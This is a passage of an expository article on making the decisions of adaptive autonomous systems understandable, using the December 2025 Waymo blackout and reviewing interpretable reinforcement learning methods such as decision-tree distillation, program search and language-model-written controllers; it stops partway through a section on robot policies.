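# Making the decisions of autonomous systems understandable to people when the environment changes

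## What it means to understand a system's decisions, and what it means for its environment to change

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a software agent that places orders. People who ride in such a system, work beside it or answer for it in court want to understand how it chooses. They also need it to keep working when conditions differ from those its builders prepared it for. The usual solution is to let the system change how it chooses, which makes its decisions harder to understand. Much of the research on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

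Researchers disagree about how to keep a system's decisions understandable while the system adapts to a changing environment. Some write the decision rule in a form that people can read, and revise it as the environment changes. Others leave the rule opaque and explain each change to it. A third group tries to interpret the written reasoning and internal activity of a large learned model. A fourth mostly doesn't try to interpret the system, and instead limits and checks the changes it can make as it adapts.

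### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the city, had hundreds of cars on the road. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a ride taken by Michele Riva, an engineer who works in AI. A minute from his destination, his car stopped without warning in front of a crowded junction where the lights were out. He waited, spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, and then walked home. "I believe the Waymo just didn't know what to do," he said, guessing that the car couldn't handle the people crossing the street.

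The company gave a different reason for the stoppages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that crossing is safe, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo had adopted this precaution when its service was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), the lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing in March 2026, reported that the company has about 70 remote assistants.

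Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, overstated the number of cars when it wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Ordinary congestion, rather than dark signals, caused some of the stops. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The failure still caused harm. SFCTA counted 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and reported that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

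Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. If that is right, the cars may well have followed their rule all evening, but the effect of following it changed. A request that used to get a prompt answer now left the car standing in the road.

Waymo then changed the rule. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director as saying that cars with this information do not need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights. Anyone who had learned in December how a Waymo behaves at a dark traffic light would now predict its behavior wrongly. Marking blackouts also does not help cars deal with flooding. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco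 after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused service again in November 2026 because several cars could not get through flooded streets.

### Policies, states, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe a system of this kind as a Markov decision process. In the notation of *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), the process consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $\mathcal{P}$ and a reward function $\mathcal{R}$. A state describes the situation fully enough that earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. At each time step, the system takes an action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the system receives a numerical reward $r$.

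The policy is whatever turns the situation into an action. In symbols it is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it can be a table, a ten-line program or a network with billions of weights. Learning aims at a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

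$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

A real system usually has only an observation $o$ of the state, such as a camera image. The probability of that observation in state $s$ is $p(o \mid s)$.

In an example with invented numbers, a car at a dark junction has three states: at the line, across, and crashed. At the line, it can request confirmation or go at once. Each time step spent requesting gives a reward of −1 and has probability $q$ of bringing an answer, after which the car crosses safely. If the car goes at once, it crosses safely 99 times in 100, with a reward of 0, and crashes 1 time in 100, with a reward of −1,000. An answer takes $1/q$ steps on average, so without discounting, the policy "always request" has an expected return of $-1/q$, and the policy "always go" has an expected return of −10.

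On a normal day, with $q = 0.5$, always requesting returns −2 and is clearly better than going, which returns −10. If a flood of requests pushes $q$ down to 0.02, always requesting returns −50. The break-even point is $q = 0.1$. The policy is equally easy to read on both days, but someone reading it could not tell whether $q$ had dropped.

The basic theory assumes that the environment does not change. As Balloch notes, a standard Markov decision process is stationary, meaning that its transition and reward functions stay the same over time.

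### What counts as understanding

Researchers have not settled on a definition of interpretability for policies. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) calls the lack of definitions the field's biggest challenge and points out that nobody has good tools for comparing, say, a decision tree with a program. A workable definition is that a person can predict what the system will do and trace the path from what it observed to what it did, both within a reasonable time.

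A person may be able to predict a system's decisions without being able to explain them, and vice versa. A San Franciscan who has watched many Waymos may predict that one will pause at an unpowered traffic light but not know that it is waiting for a remote worker. An engineer with the logs may fully trace the cause of a stop the next morning without having foreseen it.

The time limit matters because a model's size affects whether a person can understand it. Kohler and colleagues cite a measure called simulatability, the time a person needs to compute the model's output by hand. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that no type of model is interpretable as such, since a very deep decision tree fails this test and a neural network with a handful of hidden nodes may pass it. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, and one with four levels of questions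 has at most 16 endpoints, which a person can read in a minute. With 20 levels it can have over a million, too many for a person to hold in mind, although tracing a single decision still takes only 20 questions.

Even a small system can be hard to understand if a person can't grasp what each input, parameter and calculation means. The survey uses the term decomposability for systems whose parts all have such a meaning. A three-line rule over raw pixel values lacks this property, which is why Kohler and colleagues want policies that work on objects in a scene. Understanding also depends on the reader, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a passenger or a legislator.

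A readable policy, such as a short program or a small decision tree, is both what a person reads and what selects the action. An explanation is a separate account that a person or another program produces, usually after the fact and usually about a policy that nobody can read directly. The survey reserves "interpretability" for the property of the model and "explainability" for the added account, though many authors use the two words interchangeably.

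An explanation that is separate from the policy can be wrong about it. An explanation is faithful if it gives what actually determined the action, and Kohler and colleagues list unfaithfulness among the known faults of explanation methods. Waymo's blog post and Riva's guess are both separate explanations of this kind. They give different reasons why the cars stood still, and each could be correct for different cars, since Waymo told the regulator that the stops had several causes. An outsider cannot check which reason applied to Riva's car. A readable policy avoids this problem if its inputs mean what their names suggest. If a rule begins with "junction clear" and a neural network decides whether the junction is clear, the part a person most needs to understand may be inside that network.

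It also matters whether an explanation covers one decision or the whole policy. A local question is why this car stopped at this corner at 5:40 p.m., while a global one is what Waymo cars do at dark signals. "They treat them as four-way stops" is a fair global summary, but it would not have helped Riva. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 research seminar by Baier, Keane and colleagues, argues that current explanations of isolated actions miss how behavior extends over time, and that current summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to help.

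The planning researchers at that seminar also proposed a demanding test of whether an explanation has worked. A person who has understood the explanation should be able to apply it to a new situation and identify where the system's approach might fail. In a changing environment, this is the test that matters, because people will face new situations.

### Where change enters, and when

"The environment changed" can mean several different things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate them by writing out the probability of everything that happens in one step of interaction:

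$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(o \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, o)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Each factor on the right can change. The first matters only at the start of an episode, because each later state follows from the step before it. To show the five factors separately, Wibowo and colleagues built a 30-by-30 grid in which an agent has to get past ten obstacles to reach a goal, seeing only a small window around itself. They trained the agent for 250 episodes, changed one factor, and then continued training.

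| What changes | Factor | Change in the grid | A counterpart in driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | $p(s_0)$ | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | Trips begin in a new district |
| Observations | $p(o \mid s)$ | The window shifts by one square in both directions | A knock leaves a camera out of line |
| Execution of the policy | $p(a \mid s, o)$ | The scores that decide between actions become coarser through rounding | The same network runs on a chip with lower precision |
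| Dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | Obstacles that stood still now move one square per step | Braking takes longer on a wet road |
| Reward | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | Penalties and prizes take new values | The operator decides that blocking a street is worse than a late arrival |

Before the reward change, the penalty for hitting an obstacle was 100,000 times the penalty for a move. Afterwards it was only ten times the penalty for a move, so a risky short cut could become worth taking.

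A change in execution differs from the others on the list because the world outside the system stays the same. It is included because the same learned weights now produce different actions, so someone who studied the policy on the old hardware may wrongly predict what it will do on the new hardware.

An environment whose obstacles move under a fixed rule, such as one square per step, is constant. It changes only when the rule changes. The system's own learning does not count as a change in the environment, though it alters what the system sees and does.

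Some changes do not affect what the system observes, at least at first. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. If that probability falls to 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored, the agent still observes "left" 70% of the time. It can detect the change only when it moves and the picture moves the wrong way. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge that, outside a laboratory, working out which factor changed from the altered behavior is an open problem.

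The power cut is awkward to classify. The cameras presumably worked and the lights really were dark, so the observation factor was probably intact. The dark junctions were part of an unfamiliar initial state for a trip that began after the lights failed, but a change in dynamics for a car already on the road. The slow answer to a request was also a change in dynamics, and it caused most of the problems if Waymo's account is right.

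Changes differ in timing as well as source. The environment can change between training and use, so that it differs from the training environment from the system's first day in service. One benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues discuss trains simulated cars on highways and then puts them on roads with roundabouts and tunnels. The environment can also change during use, when a system that has been working well passes from one regime into another. A regime is a period in which the environment behaves in a constant way. Both kinds of change can happen together. Waymo's confirmation rule dated from an earlier, smaller service and was already a poor fit for the fleet of December 2025 when the blackout began partway through a day of service.

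### Four ways of coping

Balloch uses a test world in which an agent has learned that a yellow key opens a door. Then, without warning, only the blue key opens it. The example is simple enough to show each of the main ways a system can cope with change.

- A fixed policy can be robust enough to work before and after the change. The common recipe is domain randomization, which trains the system on many versions of the world with lighting, colors or friction drawn at random, in the hope that the real world falls somewhere among them. An agent that trained with doors of every kind might pick up keys at random until one works, and would need no adaptation at all.

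- The system can update its parameters by continuing to train after the change. Each failure with the yellow key lowers the estimated value of fetching it, until the agent goes for the blue one. The known danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what the network had learned from the old, and Balloch notes that the drop in performance can be less safe when the system is acting in the world as it learns.

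- A network can adapt within its running memory while its parameters stay fixed. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers forward from step to step, and methods such as RL² train it on many tasks so that those numbers come to record which task it is facing. One failed attempt with the yellow key could then be enough to send the agent to the blue key, with no further training; Wibowo and colleagues count this as adaptation even though no weight has moved.

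- The system can replan, if it has a model that predicts the results of its actions. In model-predictive control it searches for a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first, and searches again from wherever it has ended up. Once the model contains the fact that the yellow key fails, the next search leads to the blue one.

Deployed systems mix these. Waymo's engineers changed the software once, after the blackout, so that the cars now receive a marker indicating when an outage is under way. The rule can then stay fixed, because the change in the world is now one of its inputs. This works only for the kinds of change that someone has thought to add as inputs.

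## Why adapting makes a decision process harder to follow

Adaptation conflicts with understanding because a person can read only a small policy, and a small policy cannot act well in all the conditions of a large world. Either the policy grows until nobody can read it, or it is revised as the world changes. Each revision makes what readers knew about it out of date, as Waymo's software change did after the power cut.

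Each step can be disputed to some extent, and the strength of the conflict depends mostly on how similar successive regimes are.

### How much a person can read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how hard written rules are for people to use. They wrote the rules by hand, about which meals and medicines to recommend to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a recommendation against them, or say whether a recommendation would still be right if one observation changed. Longer rule sets added roughly 10 seconds to response times, and newly defined concepts added roughly 20 seconds. The pattern was consistent across the tasks and for both meals and medicines.

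These rule sets were small, and one example in the study had four rules and three definitions, so even short explanations take noticeable effort to read. It is less clear at what size that effort becomes prohibitive. Lage and colleagues note that it is also uncertain whether someone simplifying a decision tree should first reduce the number of nodes or the length of the paths through it.

Lage and colleagues cite studies in which people found larger models easier to interpret, and one in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people build accurate mental models of it, meaning working ideas of what the system will do and where it fails. The claim that people can read only small policies therefore holds in a modest form, which is that a given reader with a given amount of time can't practically read a policy beyond some size.

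### Whether a small policy can be enough

The best-known support for the claim that a small policy cannot cover a large world is the "big world hypothesis" of reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it as the hypothesis that in many decision problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, the system that makes the decisions. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarized a talk in which Javed added that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. He concluded that methods that never stop learning and need little computation are promising.

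Javed and Sutton argue that as agents get bigger, the world also gets more complex, because it contains other agents. For example, an agent can simulate a game of Go against a beginner by treating the beginner's moves as close to random. But to simulate a game against AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, it has to model AlphaZero's whole policy.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to make the hypothesis precise. They treat the agent as a program that runs inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can compute things inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The environment is then bigger than the agent, however large the agent grows. They also built a test problem in which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But an agent's score is how much lower its prediction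 error is than that of a copy that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. This shows that a world can reward endless adaptation, but it doesn't show whether warehouses and city streets do.

The opposing view, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls the platonic representation hypothesis, is that larger models tend to converge on a single best representation of reality, if one exists. If so, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator would work in the real world without further learning.

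This dispute is about what very large networks can represent, so it matters less for readable policies. A policy that a person can read in five minutes is far smaller than those networks, and it could fail to cover the world even if a large network succeeded.

A more direct objection is that small models often do surprisingly well. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, deny that accuracy and interpretability generally trade off. One of their examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can take over 130 variables as input, yet it seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of them. Their explanation is that many problems have a large number of almost equally accurate models, and when there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple.

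Rudin and colleagues also argue the reverse, that readability helps a system adapt. They point out that when the data change, it is much easier to find out what has gone wrong with a model if people can read it. Experiments on readable policies in changed environments bear on this more directly than the COMPAS evidence, which comes from a single prediction problem and not from a policy that has to work in many regimes. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy almost always suffers when a model becomes extremely small.

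### An example with 64 regimes

In an example with invented numbers, six conditions in a warehouse can each be true or false: the floor is wet, the lights are out, people are walking in the aisles, the main aisle is blocked, the network is down, and the day's orders are urgent. This gives $2^6 = 64$ combinations of conditions, or regimes. A robot needs 15 rules in each regime, and a careful reader takes 20 seconds to read each rule.

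If no two regimes have a rule in common, one fixed policy for all of them needs $64 \times 15 = 960$ rules, which take 5 hours and 20 minutes to read. If a program instead rewrites the policy at every change, the policy has only 15 rules at a time, which take five minutes to read, but the reader has to read a new set each time a condition flips. With four flips a day, reading the new sets for 16 days takes as long as reading all 960 rules.

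The fixed policy can reduce this burden by beginning with six yes-or-no questions that lead to the 15 rules for the current regime. Its reader then also needs only five minutes per change. A person can study the fixed policy's rules for a wet floor before the floor is wet, but the rewritten policy can contain rules that nobody has seen before. Those new rules are harder for the reader to follow, but they are also the rewritten policy's main advantage, because nobody has to foresee every regime.

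Real regimes usually share rules, and this changes the numbers a lot. In every row of the following table, 15 rules apply in each regime.

| What the rules depend on | Rules in the fixed policy | Time to read them all | Rules that change when one condition flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 15 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| Nine on no condition, the rest on one condition each | 9 + (6 × 2) = 21 | 7 minutes | 1 |
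| Each on a pair of conditions | 15 × 4 = 60 | 20 minutes | 5 |
| Each on all six conditions | 15 × 64 = 960 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 15 |

With 21 rules, there is hardly any conflict. A person can read the whole policy in seven minutes, and it needs revision only if a seventh condition turns up. Even if a program rewrote the policy at each change, the reader would have to learn only one new rule, as long as someone pointed out which one. The conflict becomes serious when conditions interact, so that the right action on a wet floor depends on whether people are nearby, whether the lights work and how urgent the orders are.

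Some worlds with a simple structure very likely have no simple optimal policy. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, showed this for Markov decision processes that have short descriptions. For example, a process with ten coins and an action for tossing each can be described by saying that action $i$ tosses coin $i$, whereas a full table of transitions would contain more than ten million probabilities. For some processes with short descriptions, the size of any optimal policy grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the description. This holds even if the policy can be any logical circuit, a much more flexible format than a list of rules. The proof assumes, as complexity theorists generally expect, that the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of computational problems, does not collapse to one of its lower levels.

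The theorem describes optimal policies in the worst case. A slightly worse policy might be short, and many problems have short optimal policies, such as always taking the same action. Liberatore points out that the optimal policy can be very short even when no algorithm can find it in general. So we can't tell from theory alone which row of the table a real warehouse is closest to.

### New concepts and short deadlines

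Adapting can also make the vocabulary of the rules harder to follow, which counting the rules doesn't measure. Suppose a sack breaks in the warehouse and plastic pellets cover the floor. The robot has rules for wet floors, and the pellets are slippery but dry. A program that revises the policy could stretch "wet" to include pellets, but then the rule would no longer mean what its readers think it means. It could also add a new condition, "loose surface", which they would have to learn. The response times that Lage and colleagues measured suggest that a new concept can slow a reader down more than some extra rules in familiar terms.

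If the robot learns from camera images, it may react to pellets through an internal feature that has no name. Baier and colleagues list this mismatch between the system's terms and the user's among the open questions from their 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They add that it is unclear how anyone would notice such a mismatch.

Speed is another problem. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second makes 3,000 choices in the five minutes it takes to read 15 rules. Nobody can follow these one by one, so a person has to learn the policy in advance, and again after each revision, or rely on the system to report the choices that matter.

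A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar considered when a system should offer an explanation without being asked. Explanations take up attention, so the group wanted the system to offer one only when it is worth that attention. One proposal was to explain before an action that the system cannot undo, or when the possible outcomes differ greatly in value.

An adaptive system's explanation would be most useful when its behavior departs from what the user expects. The group thought that detecting this might be infeasible, because the system would need a detailed model of the user's expectations. The system could instead compare its present behavior with its past behavior, but it would have to encounter similar situations often enough to detect a difference. This comparison would also miss policy changes that have not yet affected behavior.

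### What a solution would have to do

These difficulties suggest five conditions for what a person reads, whether it is the policy itself or an explanation of it. Some come from published criteria, and the others follow from the argument above.

1. A person can follow it. The Dagstuhl participants included comprehensibility and cognitive load among the things to measure.

2. It is faithful. This is also on the Dagstuhl list. Rudin and colleagues describe what happens otherwise: the news organization ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and wrongly inferred that race was important in COMPAS itself.

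3. It stays current. The Dagstuhl lists have no separate entry for this, but faithfulness requires it once a policy can change. An accurate account of Monday's policy may be false on Tuesday.

4. It says what changed. One Dagstuhl group asked for "consistency", by which it meant that an agent whose reasons have changed should explain why its explanations before and after the change differ. This is more than staying current, since a system could replace an old explanation with a correct new one and never mention that they disagree.

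5. It comes in time to act. The robotics researchers at Dagstuhl wanted to measure whether a person needs an explanation at a particular moment. Rudin and colleagues come closer to a deadline when they warn of trouble if users cannot diagnose a model in real time after the data have shifted.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A note about what changed gives people more to read, and shortening it may leave out something that determined the action. Waiting to see whether a change is permanent makes the note more reliable but delays it. How hard it is to meet all five conditions depends heavily on how often the decision process changes. A diligent reader can probably keep up with a short policy if engineers revise it once a month and publish the differences. No reader can keep up with a network that updates its weights every second unless something first picks out the few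 updates that matter.

### How researchers have stated the problem

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues listed interpretable reinforcement learning as the last of ten "grand challenges" for interpretable machine learning. They knew of no general method that both performed well and made an agent's actions or intent transparent. They expected the problem to be harder than interpreting ordinary predictions, because the agent has to gather its own data and its actions have delayed consequences.

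They split the challenge into three questions: what constraints on a policy would make it both accurate and interpretable, under what assumptions an interpretable policy can match a black box, and whether one can simplify or interpret the states that the policy works with. For the second question, they wanted a simple test that would show whether a good interpretable policy exists before anyone spends effort looking for it. Such a test would be useful because, by Liberatore's theorem, the search for a short optimal policy is hopeless for some problems.

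None of the three questions is specifically about a policy that changes after people have learned it. In 2024, the Dagstuhl participants listed explaining changing policies and plans among their open questions. They meant cases where an agent changes its decisions during execution, for example by replanning, and they considered the problem closely connected to lifelong learning. The details differ between planning and reinforcement learning, and the participants called for a general framework that captures what the cases have in common.

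The literature still gives little attention to explaining policies that change. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews papers published up to 2024 and finds 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Of the 238 papers that belong directly to the field, 55 tested their method on users, and 55 compared its explanations with those of another method. Saulières concludes that the field needs comparisons between methods, better metrics, more user studies and better interfaces, but does not list explaining a changing policy among these needs.

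## First view: write the policy in readable rules and revise them

An explanation of a policy can be wrong, and it goes out of date when the policy changes. Supporters of the first view avoid both problems by making the policy itself readable, so people need no separate explanation. For example, if COMPAS had been a readable score, ProPublica would not have needed the approximation that misled it.

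People can also repair a readable policy. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a decision tree to play a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a bouncing ball from falling out. The tree had 31 nodes, counting both questions and endpoints, and it played perfectly in tests. An automatic checker then found a flaw that the tests had missed. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers read through the tree, found the region where it chose a clearly bad action, and added one node at the top to handle that case. The checker then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

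The proof assumes the physics of the toy game, including a minimum vertical speed for the ball. Bastani and colleagues also found that a slightly longer paddle removed the flaw without any change to the tree. So the proof applies only to this policy in this environment, and it no longer holds if either changes. With a readable policy, people can at least rerun the check in seconds if they can write down the new physics. The neural network that the tree was copied from did not have this flaw, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

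### Copying a network into a decision tree

The 31-node tree came from a method called VIPER. Trees are hard to train directly by trial and error. On cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, an earlier method that did so reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts. VIPER instead uses distillation, which means training a simpler policy to imitate a more complex one. It works as follows:

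1. Train a neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning. For any state $s$ the network supplies an action, and for each action $a$ an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow.
2. Let the network play, and record each state with the action it chose.
3. Fit a decision tree to a sample of these records, in which states with more at stake appear more often.
4. Let the tree play. It makes mistakes and reaches states that the network would have avoided, so add those states to the records, each with the action that the network would have taken there.
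5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and keep the tree that performs best.

The stake in step 3 is the difference between carrying on as the network would and taking the worst available action:

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected return if the network stays in control. In Pong, the stake is small while the ball is far away and large just before it reaches the paddle. Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem to show why the stake matters. One policy agrees with the network in every state except the one where it has to turn, and so earns nothing. Another policy disagrees with the network almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

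The weighting makes the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21 in the original Atari version of Pong, while the same procedure without weighting needed 7,967. A score of 20 took only 127 nodes. If a reader spends 20 seconds on each path through the tree, as in the warehouse example, the tree that scores 20 takes about 21 minutes to read and the 769-node tree that scores 21 takes just over two hours.

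On harder tasks, the tree can be too large for a person to read in practice. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes, which would take 27 hours to read at ten seconds per node. A computer can still check this tree.

Later researchers found other limits. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree approximates the network well, the copied tree performs badly. Distillation also has a disadvantage mainly when the environment changes. After the network learns something new, VIPER fits a new tree from scratch, and nothing in the method keeps that tree similar to the old one. The reader could therefore have to learn a completely different set of questions after a small change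 in behavior.

### Searching a small language for a program

A program can be much more compact than a tree, because one line of arithmetic can replace hundreds of yes-or-no questions. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for such programs with a method called neurally directed program search (NDPS). They tested it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator.

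A person first writes a "sketch", a grammar that fixes which programs the search may consider. The TORCS sketch allows the program to switch between PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller pushes a quantity toward a target using the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the rate at which the quantity is changing. In simplified notation, the grammar is:

```
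program    ::=  controller
             |  if condition then program else program
condition  ::=  (weighted sum of the latest sensor readings) > 0
             |  condition and condition
             |  condition or condition
controller ::=  c1 * (current error)
              + c2 * (sum of recent errors)
              + c3 * (previous reading - latest reading)
```

The search needs a guide, because tiny edits to a program can change its total reward erratically. NDPS therefore trains a neural network to drive first, and looks for a program $e$ whose actions are close to those of the network $e_{\mathcal{N}}$ over a set $\mathcal{H}$ of recorded sensor histories:

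$$d(e_{\mathcal{N}}, e) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert e(h) - e_{\mathcal{N}}(h) \rVert$$

In each round, the current program drives a lap, and the network gives the action it would have taken at each moment. NDPS adds these moments to $\mathcal{H}$, for the same reason that VIPER lets its tree play. It then lists programs with a similar structure, starting with the shorter ones, fits the constants in each, and switches to the program whose actions are closest to the network's. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

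One program that it found for the accelerator is equivalent to this:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the center line:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01  * (sum of the last five values of target - rpm)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The car aims for a slightly higher engine speed when it is almost exactly in the middle of the track. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors. That is useful to know if a sensor might fail. When Verma and colleagues wanted to test faulty sensors, they could tell from the programs which two to block. They also proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the acceleration command cannot jump by more than 0.49.

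The constants are harder to understand. A reader can see that the target is 0.44 but not why 0.44 is better than 0.45, because that depends on the network's behavior and the results of the search. So a reader can easily predict and trace the program's decisions, but can only partly tell from the program why they are good.

Using a readable program made the car somewhat slower. On the easier of two tracks, the program averaged 61.6 seconds a lap and the network 54.3. On the harder one, the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds and the network 1 minute 50 seconds. But the program steered more smoothly, and Verma and colleagues found that it coped better with unfamiliar tracks. When they removed the sketch, the search found no program in twelve hours that could finish a race.

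The search can only find policies that the sketch allows, so the method depends on a person who knows roughly what a good policy looks like. If the environment changes and the new conditions require something other than switching between PID controllers, a person has to write a new sketch first.

### Passing decisions through named objects

The accelerator program works with engine speed, a quantity that already has a name. A system that sees through a camera receives pixels, and rules about pixels mean nothing to a person. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, work with a design called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agents, which forces every decision to pass through named concepts. It has three stages:

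$$s_t \;\rightarrow\; \text{objects} \;\rightarrow\; \text{relations} \;\rightarrow\; a_t$$

An object extractor turns the latest video frames into a list of objects, such as a ball and a paddle, and their positions. A relation extractor applies fixed formulas to that list to calculate distances and speeds. An action selector then chooses the action from those relations alone, so it cannot use anything in the image that the earlier stages did not extract. A person who thinks the system relies on the wrong concept can revise the list of concepts.

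The last stage of the design takes meaningful inputs, but it can still be long. Grandien and colleagues trained a neural network on the relations and then converted it into if-then rules that vote on the action. They acknowledge that the rules are hard to interpret. There are many of them, their conditions are long, and rules that recommend different actions can apply at the same time. To trace one decision, a reader has to find every rule that applies and count the votes.

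### Language models that write the controller

Large language models have changed this line of work because they can write programs in an ordinary language such as Python, with names and comments, and need no hand-made grammar. They are less good at choosing the numerical constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write the structure of the program and a separate optimizer to tune the constants. Tuning improved the results on all five tasks, and raised the reward for a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, from 34 to 153.

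All five programs have fewer than 35 lines, and Bosio and colleagues say that people can read, edit and debug them. But short code can still mislead a reader. Their program for catching a ball in a cup moves the cup sideways only if the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so this condition is always true and has no effect. In the program for a running robot, the opening comment lists the inputs as eight positions followed by nine velocities, but the variable that the language model named `vel` contains the fourth to sixth inputs, which are positions. A reader who trusts that name will misunderstand the policy, even though the robot runs exactly the code they are reading. The code that determines the action is therefore an accurate explanation of the policy, but the comments and variable names may not be.

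*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write policies for video games and simulated robots. For the games, the language model receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and velocities, and a list of possible actions. It gets no rules or demonstrations. It writes a Python function that takes the current objects and returns an action, and this function plays one episode on its own. The language model then receives its program, a record of play and the score, and writes a revised program. The loop runs for 20 episodes. Each revision starts from the latest program, and the system also saves the best program so far.

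Pong shows how the loop works. One early program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and held still when it was within 8 pixels of it:

```
target = ball.y
tolerance = 8
```

The record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The language model changed the target to the height that the ball would reach in five time steps at its current speed, and narrowed the tolerance:

```
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
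tolerance = 4
```

Suppose the paddle's center is 104 pixels below the top of the screen, and the ball is at 100 pixels and moving down 3 pixels per step. The old program keeps the paddle still because it is only 4 pixels from the ball. The new program calculates a target of 115 and moves the paddle down immediately. In the next episode, the score rose from −8 to +18, on a scale from −21 to +21.

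A reader can tell from this revision, in a few seconds, what the paddle will now do differently. The revision also shows what changed, which was one of the conditions for a solution. Each edit's contribution is less clear, because the language model changed the target and the tolerance together and the comparison uses one episode before the revision and one after.

The finished Pong program took 7 calls to the language model and about 25,000 steps of play. PPO, a standard method for training neural networks by reinforcement learning, scored higher in Pong after 20 million steps. With that much training, it beat the written programs in two of the other five Atari games and lost to them in three. Once written, the programs run without the language model and choose an action in 11 millionths of a second.

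For robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, Ahmed and colleagues use a different kind of policy, because each motor needs a precise force:

$$\text{motor forces} = \operatorname{clip}\bigl(W\,\hat{\phi}(o,t)\bigr)$$

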